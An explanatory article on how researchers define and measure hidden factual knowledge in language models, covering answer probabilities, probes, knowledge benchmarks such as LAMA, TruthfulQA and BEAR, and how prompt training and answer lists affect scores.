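# How researchers define and measure hidden knowledge in language models

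## What it can mean for a language model to know a fact

A large language model stores factual information in its parameters, the numerical weights it learns in training. People usually test what it has stored by asking it questions, but a model can answer wrongly even when its output probabilities, or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, favour the right one. Researchers call this hidden knowledge, and how much of it they find depends heavily on how they define "knowing".

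In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The gold answer, the one the dataset records as correct, is "Volvo Buses". Gemma's most probable answer was "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58, with a probability of 0.761. "Volvo", which also counts as correct, had a probability of 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. A closed-book test, in which a model must answer from its parameters without documents or search, would mark Gemma wrong and suggest that it does not know who makes the bus. But a small classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked "Volvo Buses" first among six candidate answers. Whether this shows that Gemma knew the answer depends on what the answer probabilities, the samples and the classifier's ranking each measure.

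### From probabilities to answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*: "Charles" should come out as a very likely first token and, once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" as the likeliest second. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

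P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Darwin" 0.95 (invented figures), the probability of the full answer is their product, 0.57. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score below short ones whether or not they are true. Some researchers correct for this by taking the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens.

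To produce text, a program must pick tokens from these distributions. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) define in *Text Generation* as always taking the most probable token. This does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose one first token has probability 0.5 and its best continuation also has probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the first answer, which has probability 0.25, although the second has probability 0.36.

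Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Temperature is a setting that controls this randomness by dividing the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. For example, a token that is 64 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 8 times as likely at temperature 2. At temperature 1, an answer with probability 0.012, such as "Volvo" above, should appear about 12 times in 1,000 draws.

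The model does most of its computing before it produces any of these probabilities. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, passes each token through 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict some property from the hidden states without changing the model itself. For factual questions, the property is usually whether a given answer is correct. A linear probe, which is a common type, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the uses and limitations of probes.

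Training and testing a probe both require answers that a grader has labeled. Gekhman and colleagues used another language model as the grader and checked 1,080 of its labels by hand. Exact matching against the gold answer takes less computation, but it would have rejected between 60 and 81 percent of the correct answers, including "Volvo", depending on the type of question.

Researchers often summarise how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers with the AUC, also written AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two answers belong to different questions, a score can get a high AUC just by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states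 added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question.

### Four choices behind every measurement

Any study of what a model knows has to settle which candidate answers to consider, how to score them, what criterion the scores must meet to count as knowledge, and what to compare the result with. The Volvo question shows how much each choice matters. Gekhman and colleagues obtained the scores below for four of the six candidates. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "correct" when a prompt asks whether the proposed answer is right.

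| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |

Suppose the only candidates are "Volvo", the right answer, and "BMW engines", and a model knows the fact if it gives the right answer the higher probability. Gemma then knows the fact, and the other two columns give the same result. If "BMW" replaces "BMW engines", Gemma does not know the fact, because "Volvo" scores 0.012 and "BMW" scores 0.761. When the probe scores this second pair, Gemma knows the fact again, with 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.024 for "BMW". But if the criterion is that the right answer must score above 0.5, Gemma does not know the fact, because 0.080 is too low.

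Whether knowledge counts as hidden depends on which measures of the model's output are compared with the probe. The probe correctly ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" and the answer's probability does not, which looks like hidden knowledge. But P(True), which comes from the model's ordinary output, also ranks "Volvo Buses" higher, by 0.980 to 0.941. If the comparison includes P(True), this pair shows no hidden knowledge.

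The wrong answers in a test must be chosen carefully, because easy ones make every method look better than it is. If the question is which company made a particular Volvo bus, most companies drawn at random would be obviously wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took their wrong answers from the model's own samples, which included harder ones such as "BMW".

Researchers differ most in the criterion they use. Some ask whether the right answer ranks first, or what share of the probability it holds among the candidates. That share depends on which candidates are included. "Volvo" holds under 2 percent against "BMW" and nearly all of it against "BMW engines". Others set a threshold, or count the pairs in which a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. The strictest version requires this in every pair. Some studies look only at behaviour and count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce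 it in a context like the text it trained on.

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can also depend on how the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a lenient rule, counting knowledge as accessible if at least one rewording of a question brings out a correct answer. Among questions that models got right under some wordings and wrong under others, the median share of correct responses was 0.17 for a Gemma model and 0.13 for a Llama model, so a majority rule would reclassify most of these cases as not knowing. A single correct answer can also mislead. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues describe a model that correctly placed Acolman Municipality in Mexico, then placed it in Pakistan when the context around the question changed. They picked such cases after seeing the errors, but they also measured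 the pattern more systematically. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they split facts the model had answered correctly by how much its hidden state shifted when the question changed form. Accuracy on new forms of the question was 83.8 percent for facts with stable hidden states and 66.3 percent for those with unstable ones.

*KScope* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on whether a model knows a fact with five statuses. These depend on whether the model favours one answer or several, and whether the right answer is among them. If the model favours no option over any other, *KScope* classes its knowledge as "absent".

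There may be no neutral way to ask a model whether it knows a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that facts a model learns on one task during training often fail to appear on other tasks, and that different tasks rely on different subsets of parameters for the same fact. If this holds generally, a measurement that uses one form of question applies only to that form, and two forms can give different results without either being wrong.

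### Definitions from philosophy

Philosophers have worked on what it takes to know something for much longer than computer scientists have. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five standard accounts and wrote a version of each for language models:

- From Crispin Sartwell, knowledge as true belief. A model believes a statement if it gives it high confidence relative to the alternatives. To count as knowledge, the model must also believe everything that follows from the statement, and nothing that contradicts it.
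- From Robert Nozick, justified true belief. The demand for complete consistency goes, and in its place the model, or its inference, must offer some justification.
- From Timothy Williamson, knowledge as a basic notion that nothing simpler can explain. The version for models is that the statement sits in the model's "knowledge bank", whatever that turns out to be.
- From Linda Zagzebski, belief that arises from intellectual virtue, which here means that only truthfulness moves the model to believe the statement.
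- From J. L. Austin, belief that supports correct predictions on relevant matters. Consistency counts, but only probably and only where it is relevant.

They tried several of these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so it fails Sartwell's test. It passes Austin's because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. It also passes the justification test, because when asked to explain step by step, it gave correct reasons and said that platypuses lack some of the usual features of mammals.

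Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue account had the most support overall, with 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists agreeing with it, but nobody yet knows how to test it on a language model. Austin's account is close to how researchers evaluate models in practice. Sixty percent of the philosophers disagreed with it, although the word "useful" in the survey's phrasing may have put some of them off. Asked whether today's models know anything, 54 percent of philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes, while computer scientists split almost evenly, 31 percent to 34 percent.

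Even if researchers agreed on a definition of knowledge, they would still have to decide how to measure it. Sartwell's account requires high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives, but leaves open which alternatives to use and how high the confidence must be. Gemma gives "Volvo" a higher output probability than "BMW engines", but not a higher one than "BMW". The account also requires belief in everything that follows from the statement, which no experiment can fully check. Fierro and colleagues tested one consequence and one contradiction in their example, and note that a proper test would need a large sample. Two laboratories could accept the same definition and still report opposite results about the same model because they chose different alternatives and samples.

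Gekhman and colleagues therefore based their definition on a procedure that counts correctly ranked answer pairs. Their measure ignores related facts, however, so a model with the platypus contradiction could still get a perfect score. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on a practical definition, and relies instead on what models output.

### Knowing an answer and detecting an error

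Much of the evidence that models know more than they say comes from experiments that test whether wrong answers can be detected from a model's hidden states. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), for instance, reports that probes trained on the tokens containing the exact answer detected errors better than earlier methods. But detecting an error doesn't require knowing the correct answer, unless there are only two possible answers. If the question is whom somebody married, ruling out one name still leaves many others.

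A probe can also detect errors without any information about the particular fact, since it may only be picking up that the model is uncertain. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling anything about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text. That association produces a correct completion when the sentence is about where he studied and a false one when it is about where he was born. To find errors of this type, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. A large shift meant that the wrong answer depended on the subject. On these errors, existing detection methods reached an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 for a Llama model, compared with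 0.86 to 0.93 on errors with no such dependence. Association errors made up about 16 percent of the Llama model's mistakes, so a detector could miss most of them and still score well on average. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 looks like an error of the same type, though in that one case the probe ranked it below both right answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model need not represent whether its output is correct, because correctness is a relation between the output and the world. In its experiments, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found reliable gains over signals from the output, but their size varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.029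 to the AUC for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. When the task was to tell whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, they added only 0.0016 and 0.0040. The gains were smaller on the identifier task, even though the probe on its own was stronger there, because the output signals were already close to perfect.

A probe that detects an error in a problem almost perfectly may still be poor at predicting whether the model's final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model variants they tested, a linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. The task was arithmetic on numbers given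 in the prompt, which differs from recalling a stored fact.

The choice of training examples also affects whether a probe measures knowledge. If researchers train it on whatever answers a model gives, most correct examples come from questions the model can answer and most incorrect ones from questions it cannot. The probe may then learn to recognise which questions the model can answer, which is little help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at temperature 2. They did not check whether the usual training data would have misled their probe.

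## Ranking and probability share over a fixed list of answers

Many tests of factual knowledge fix the candidate answers in advance and compare the probabilities a model gives them. An early and influential one is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ____", with the right word from a list of about 21,000.

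Most of LAMA's facts came from Wikidata, an open database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wrote one template sentence for each of 41 relations and hid the object. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word above every other word on a fixed list. The list contained only tokens that all the models in the study shared, so every answer had to be a single token.

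Their best model was BERT-large, which Google had trained to fill in hidden words rather than to continue a text. On the Wikidata facts, it put the right word first 32.3 percent of the time, averaged over the relations. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation would score 22.0 percent, so much of BERT's score may not reflect knowledge of individual facts. BERT did much better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5 percent) than on relations where a subject can have several objects (24.3 percent). On smaller sets it scored 10.5 percent for dates and places of birth and death, 19.2 percent for common sense and 17.4 percent for reworded quiz questions.

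Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a different sentence might have brought the right word to the top. Later researchers trained prompts to do this. Under LAMA's rule, some reasonable answers also count as errors. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT gave "dogs" a probability of about 0.74 and the gold answer, "dog", about 0.09. But lucky guesses raise the score, so it isn't strictly a lower bound.

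### Best answer or share of probability

A test with a short list of options can use answers of any length. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, collected 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question has several true and false reference answers. In the multiple-choice version, a program places each answer after the question and records its probability separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. Researchers calculate two scores from these probabilities:

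MC1 = 1 if the best true answer is more probable than every false answer, and 0 otherwise

MC2 = total probability of the true answers ÷ total probability of all the listed answers

They then average each score over the questions. The table below shows how the two scores can disagree. The answers and probabilities are invented. Real sentences would have far smaller probabilities, but only the relative sizes matter.

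| Answer to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" | True? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks into pieces (best answer) | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| You might cut yourself | yes | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| You have to replace it | yes | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| You get seven years of bad luck | no | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Bad luck follows you for seven years | no | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| You will be unlucky | no | 0.01 | 0.14 |
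| You bring a curse on yourself | no | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Model A fails MC1 because it gives "seven years of bad luck" a probability of 0.25 and the best true answer only 0.20. But its three true answers together have 0.55 of the 0.85 total probability on the list, so its MC2 is 0.65. Model B passes MC1 because it gives the best true answer 0.20 and the most likely false answer 0.15, but its true answers together have only 0.22 of the 0.80 total, so its MC2 is 0.275.

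MC2 also depends on how many versions of each answer are on the list. If the list left out "Bad luck follows you for seven years" and the curse, Model B's MC2 would rise to 0.43 with no change in the model. This is a concern for TruthfulQA. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) explains that many of the benchmark's reference answers are paraphrases of one another because its creators first wrote them to help grade free-text answers.

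The definition of MC2 also varies between papers. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines it as above, but *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the percentage of questions on which the true answers have a higher total probability than the false ones. Under the second definition, Model A scores 1 on the mirror question and Model B scores 0.

None of the models that Lin and colleagues tested did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice task, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. The researchers intended the questions to be hard, and while writing the first 437 they discarded any that GPT-3 consistently got right. A model that has learned to imitate web text may assign a high probability to a popular myth and still produce the true answer under a different prompt, so failing MC1 does not show that it lacks the fact. Lin and colleagues note that it would be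 hard to establish whether a model "really" knows an answer. By 2025 the trend with size had reversed, and the most capable models generally scored highest.

### What the probability of an answer measures

Both MC1 and MC2 use the probability of an exact wording. Besides favouring short answers, this penalises answers that people can phrase in many ways, because the different wordings split the answer's total probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this second problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

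In their example, the question is which North American country has the most people. Given "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 ranks "USA" higher. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 ranks "Canada" higher, although it can still readily produce a correct answer in its own words. The list makes the model appear to lack knowledge that its own answers would show, which is the opposite of hidden knowledge. Gemma's near-zero probability for "Volvo Buses" may have a similar cause, since "Volvo" is the more common name.

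*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when this competition can be ruled out as the cause of a wrong choice. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, and everything outside the list has 0.15. Adding all of that 0.15 to the second option would raise it only to 0.40, so it would still rank below the first. But when the answers are whole sentences, most of the probability usually lies outside the list, so competition can seldom be ruled out this way.

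Researchers commonly use one of three scores to rank the options:

- Raw probability: P(answer | question)
- Length-normalised score: [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token n)] ÷ n, where each token's probability depends on the question and the tokens before it
- Prior-corrected score: P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt fits the type of task but leaves out the question. For one set of common-sense questions, Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:". As an invented example, suppose "U.S. of A." has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "Canada" has 0.05 and 0.01. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 100 for "U.S. of A." and 5 for "Canada", so "U.S. of A." now ranks higher.

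They compared the scores on 16 test sets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 model on four of them.

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

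The prior-corrected score was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 sets for this model. Holtzman and colleagues attribute its advantage to surface form competition, and tested this on questions about cause and effect. They reversed the questions so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which left no alternative wordings to compete. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw probability, that accuracy should have risen. It rose for only four of the eight models and fell for three, including the two largest, so this evidence is weaker than they suggest. A clearer example from the same test compares "It was 3 AM" with "it was 3:30AM" as reasons for a bar to close. The two are equally good reasons, but the first was about 50 times as probable. In the reversed version they scored almost the same.

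Length normalisation can favour long words whose later tokens are easy to guess. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of "souvenir", which some models split into "so", "uven" and "ir". If, for illustration, these tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the whole word has a probability of about 0.005, but its length-normalised score is equivalent to a probability of 0.17 per token. It therefore ranks above the single-token word "gift" with a probability of 0.05, although "gift" is ten times as probable.

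Prior correction works badly when the general plausibility of an answer is useful evidence, because dividing by the prior removes that evidence. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd even without the context. Prior correction also complicates research on hidden knowledge, because a model doesn't divide by a prior when it writes an answer. If a study compares a prior-corrected ranking with the answers a model produces, some of the gap between them may come from the correction.

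### Two later tests of relational facts

*BEAR* keeps LAMA's template sentences but allows answers of any length. For the capital of Uganda, it compares the probability of "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" with that of the same sentence ending in "Thimphu", "Buenos Aires" and so on. *BEAR* counts the fact as known if the true sentence has the highest total probability. The test has 7,731 facts across 60 relations, most with about 23 options.

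Wiland and colleagues also tried to stop models from scoring well without knowing the facts. In LAMA, "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72 percent of the items about which continent a place is on. In BEAR, every option for a relation is correct equally often, so always choosing the same one scores no better than guessing at random. They removed subjects that give the answer away, such as "Apple Watch" when the question is who makes it.

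Chance accuracy on BEAR is 4.7 percent. The 22 models tested scored between 11.4 percent, for the small multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa-base, and 66.9 percent, for Llama 2 13B. BERT-large scored 19.9 percent. These scores average three templates per relation, and the wording mattered more for some models than others. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80 percent when the sentence mentioned a "governmental seat" instead, while the Llama 2 models showed no such drop.

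Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, dropped the template sentence, partly because its wording can leak information. For example, "is elected" rules out "professor", while "has the position of" does not. They gave the model only a run of examples, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", from which it had to infer that a birth year should follow. They settled on 50 examples. Including people unknown to the model did little harm, but false birth years for real people sharply lowered the probability of nearby correct answers.

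The team then scored the same facts in two ways. In the first, they let the model write a few tokens and checked whether the right answer was among them. In the second, they checked whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability among 100 options. The 99 wrong options were answers to other questions about the same relation, so random guessing would score 1 percent. The table gives average accuracy for four models on 12 relations.

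| Input | Free generation | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Human-written prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Prompts mined by machine | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Using a list raised accuracy by 17 to 26 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers. A model that has to continue "Peter Grünberg was born in" may start with a city when the expected answer is a year. Another likely reason is that the list leaves out some of the wrong answers the model would have given. If a model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer that isn't among the 100 options, it can still be marked correct for ranking the right answer first among them. The two scores alone don't show how much each effect contributes, so the difference between the scores is not a clean measure of hidden knowledge.

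The team then used the 100-option test to compare 49 models on 20,000 facts. Llama 2 scored 0.741 at 7 billion parameters and 0.846 at 70 billion. Chat-trained models nearly always scored lower than their base models. The researchers read this as a loss of latent knowledge, but a ranking cannot show whether training erased the facts or only made them harder to bring out with this kind of input. They also caution that a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Germany to Berlin in the right way, but may not know that the relation is called "capital".

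### How wrong options change the score

Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses at random among m options for the rest. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. If k is 0.4, the model scores 70 percent with two options, 55 percent with four, 43 percent with 23 and 41 percent with 100. Guessing therefore raises scores a lot on short lists and very little beyond about 20 options. BEAR's results are consistent with this. Its one-to-one relations have up to 60 options and a chance level of 1.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the other relations. Llama 2 13B scored 66.5 percent on the one-to-one relations and 67.0 percent on the others, while the smallest GPT-2 model scored 9.4 and 14.0 percent. The two groups also contain different relations, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

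In long lists, the difficulty of the wrong options matters more than their number. If a model has learned only that somebody was born in France, it will be right half the time when a list of 100 birthplaces contains two French towns, but 1 percent of the time when all 100 are French. BEAR takes its wrong options from the same relation, as do Wu and colleagues. This keeps out absurd options, but scores can still depend on how many plausible ones the list contains. Gekhman and colleagues sampled wrong answers from the model itself, which targets the mistakes it is likely to make.

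The wording of the options can also give away the answer. TruthfulQA's MC1 version has between 2 and 13 options per question, and random guessing scores 22.6 percent according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). That study put the options in the prompt and had the model choose, which became common practice. A model that can see all the options may pick the right one because the others are paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6 percent without using the question.

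TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models did better on it than on the older version, which the creators took as a sign that the extra options had not been helping models and that past results were probably valid. The comparison is weak, however, because guessing gives 50 percent on the new version. The new version also has surface cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using six features, such as length and hedging, reached 68.9 percent on it without seeing the questions. A quarter of the true answers opened with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2 percent and left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

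Researchers still use fixed lists. *No One Size Fits All*, from February 2026, reports MC1 as its main TruthfulQA score so that its methods are comparable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends dropping the options. Instead, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks it against the gold answer. This method avoids the cues in the options, and it changed the ranking of several models. However, it measures only the answer a model writes, so it cannot reveal knowledge the model fails to express.

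### When a model's own rankings disagree

A model can also rank candidate answers by how strongly it says yes when asked whether each one is correct, much like the P(True) scores for the Volvo question. Researchers call the mismatch between this ranking and the probabilities of the answers themselves the generator-validator gap. Earlier work checked whether models endorsed the answers they had produced. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared the two rankings over all the candidate answers, using these scores:

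generator score = log [p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the answer's first token

validator score = log [P(yes) ÷ P(no)]

They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Among correct answers, the correlation for Gemma 2 2B was 0.55 for naming the category something belongs to and 0.33 for synonyms. It was 0.19 for trivia questions from TriviaQA and 0.06 for guessing the last word of a passage.

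A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model is inconsistent. Gemma answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of" because "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. Another example from the same paper is harder to explain this way. Gemma ranks "fruit" as the most probable continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

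Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to make the validator's ranking follow the generator's. The correlation between the two rose by an average of 0.318, but accuracy sometimes fell. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, while the share of correct answers that the model endorsed fell from 63.7 to 39.8 percent. The generator also ranked correct answers lower, with their mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) falling from 0.528 to 0.096. The Llama models' generator accuracy changed little on the same questions.

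## Trained prompts and probes: retrieving a fact or teaching it

BERT's LAMA score depends on the prompts researchers wrote, so later teams used example facts to find better ones. They raised the score by more than half, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from facts BERT had already stored. Fitting a prompt to known facts is a form of training. It can bring out what the model encodes (elicitation) or supply information from the examples (teaching), and both raise the score. Probes have the same problem because researchers also fit them to labeled examples.

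### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words connecting them. For instance, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the prompt "x was born in y". They also made paraphrases by machine-translating prompts into German and back. For each relation, they picked the prompt that got the most answers right on a separate set of about 950 Wikidata facts. The best single prompts raised BERT-base's score from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 percent. Tiny changes in wording sometimes had large effects. For example, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about sports positions added 23.2 percentage points.

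*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses prompts that need not make sense to a reader. Each prompt consists of the subject, five or seven tokens that stay the same for every subject, and a gap for the answer. The tokens start out blank. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the right answers on the training facts more probable, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. For sports positions, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Prompts with five tokens scored 42.9 percent, and those with seven scored 43.3 percent. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

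Inside BERT-base, every token becomes a vector of 768 numbers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, optimised these vectors directly, whether or not they matched any real token. Their method, OptiPrompt, leaves the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only the prompt vectors, to minimise this quantity over 800 training facts per relation:

loss = −average of log P(right answer | subject, prompt vectors)

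It worked best when the vectors started from the words of LAMA's own sentences. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out questions whose answers are easier to guess from the subject's name.

| Prompt | All relations | Capitals only | Without telltale names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's sentences | 31.1 | 68.0 | 21.8 |
| Mined or paraphrased (best single) | 34.1 | 65.0 | 28.7 |
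| AutoPrompt (5 tokens) | 42.2 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 38.4 |

The trained prompts did worse than the hand-written sentences on capitals. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts bring out capitals well and that an automatic search has trouble finding them. But answers also hardly ever repeat in these relations, so guessing a common answer rarely helps. This is the expected result if much of the gain elsewhere came from better guessing, although the group contains only two relations.

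### Predicting facts that were not in the training data

All three teams kept the test facts out of their training sets. Otherwise a prompt could store the answers, since even five OptiPrompt vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers. Training might then seem unable to help, because learning that Dante was born in Florence gives no information about where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues showed that training can help anyway, by predicting LAMA's answers without a language model. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training data for each relation got 17.3 percent right. A second program that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6 percent right. It scored 62.0 percent on manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" and "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer, and 59.6 percent on memberships, apparently by linking the word "football" to FIFA.

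Removing the overlap stops a prompt from memorising individual test answers. It does not change how often each answer comes up or which names go with which answers, because the training and test facts come from the same database.

This can matter a lot for LAMA's continent questions, most of which have the answer "Antarctica". The table gives percentage accuracy on the test's 975 places, split by whether they are in Antarctica.

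| Method | All 975 places | 705 in Antarctica | 270 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Antarctica" | 72.3 | 100 | 0 |
| LAMA's sentence | 25.4 | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 16.9 | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 78.6 | 98.0 | 27.8 |
| OptiPrompt | 86.3 | 99.9 | 50.7 |

OptiPrompt got 593 more places right than LAMA's hand-written sentence, "x is located in ____", and 464 of them were in Antarctica. A prompt that pushed BERT towards answering "Antarctica" would get those 464 right without retrieving any facts. That would not explain the other 129, some of which may be facts that the hand-written sentence failed to bring out because it does not ask for a continent. For Snowdon, BERT completed that sentence with "Wales", which is true but counts as an error. With the AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts, it answered "Antarctica". On this relation, the hand-written sentence therefore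 understates what BERT knows, but most of the trained prompts' gains come from places where always answering "Antarctica" would be right.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that for some relations, some answers were much more common than others, and they also reported an average that counts every distinct answer equally. Always guessing the most common answer scores 22.0 percent on the usual measure but only 2.2 percent on this one. Their best single prompts gained three points on the usual measure but none on this one, where BERT-base scored 22.8 percent with either those prompts or LAMA's sentences. The weighted combination still helped, reaching 26.6 percent.

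### Training a prompt on a model that has no facts

Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts exploit such patterns by training them on a network with BERT's architecture but random parameters. This network has learned nothing, so any correct answer must come from the prompt's training data or from luck. OptiPrompt still got 16.6 percent right, averaged over the relations. On continents it scored 72.3 percent, the same as answering "Antarctica" every time. Most of its other correct answers were also the most common answer for the relation.

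A second control kept BERT's trained layers but replaced its token vectors with random ones. This cuts the link between words and whatever BERT had learned about them. OptiPrompt averaged 20.3 percent on this model and AutoPrompt 4.0 percent. Training all the parameters of the two control models, instead of just a prompt, gave 25.8 percent for the model with random token vectors and 21.0 percent for the fully random one, so the prompts had not captured all the patterns in the data.

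Subtracting 16.6 from OptiPrompt's 48.6 would not reliably measure BERT's knowledge. The subtraction may remove too much, because BERT may have stored some of the facts that the random network guesses. It may also remove too little, because a random network is harder to steer than a trained one. AutoPrompt got nothing right on the fully random network, but on the real BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of them made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position it was asked to name. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and any answer in the training data from their prompts. They also acknowledged that, when the training data is very uneven, their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

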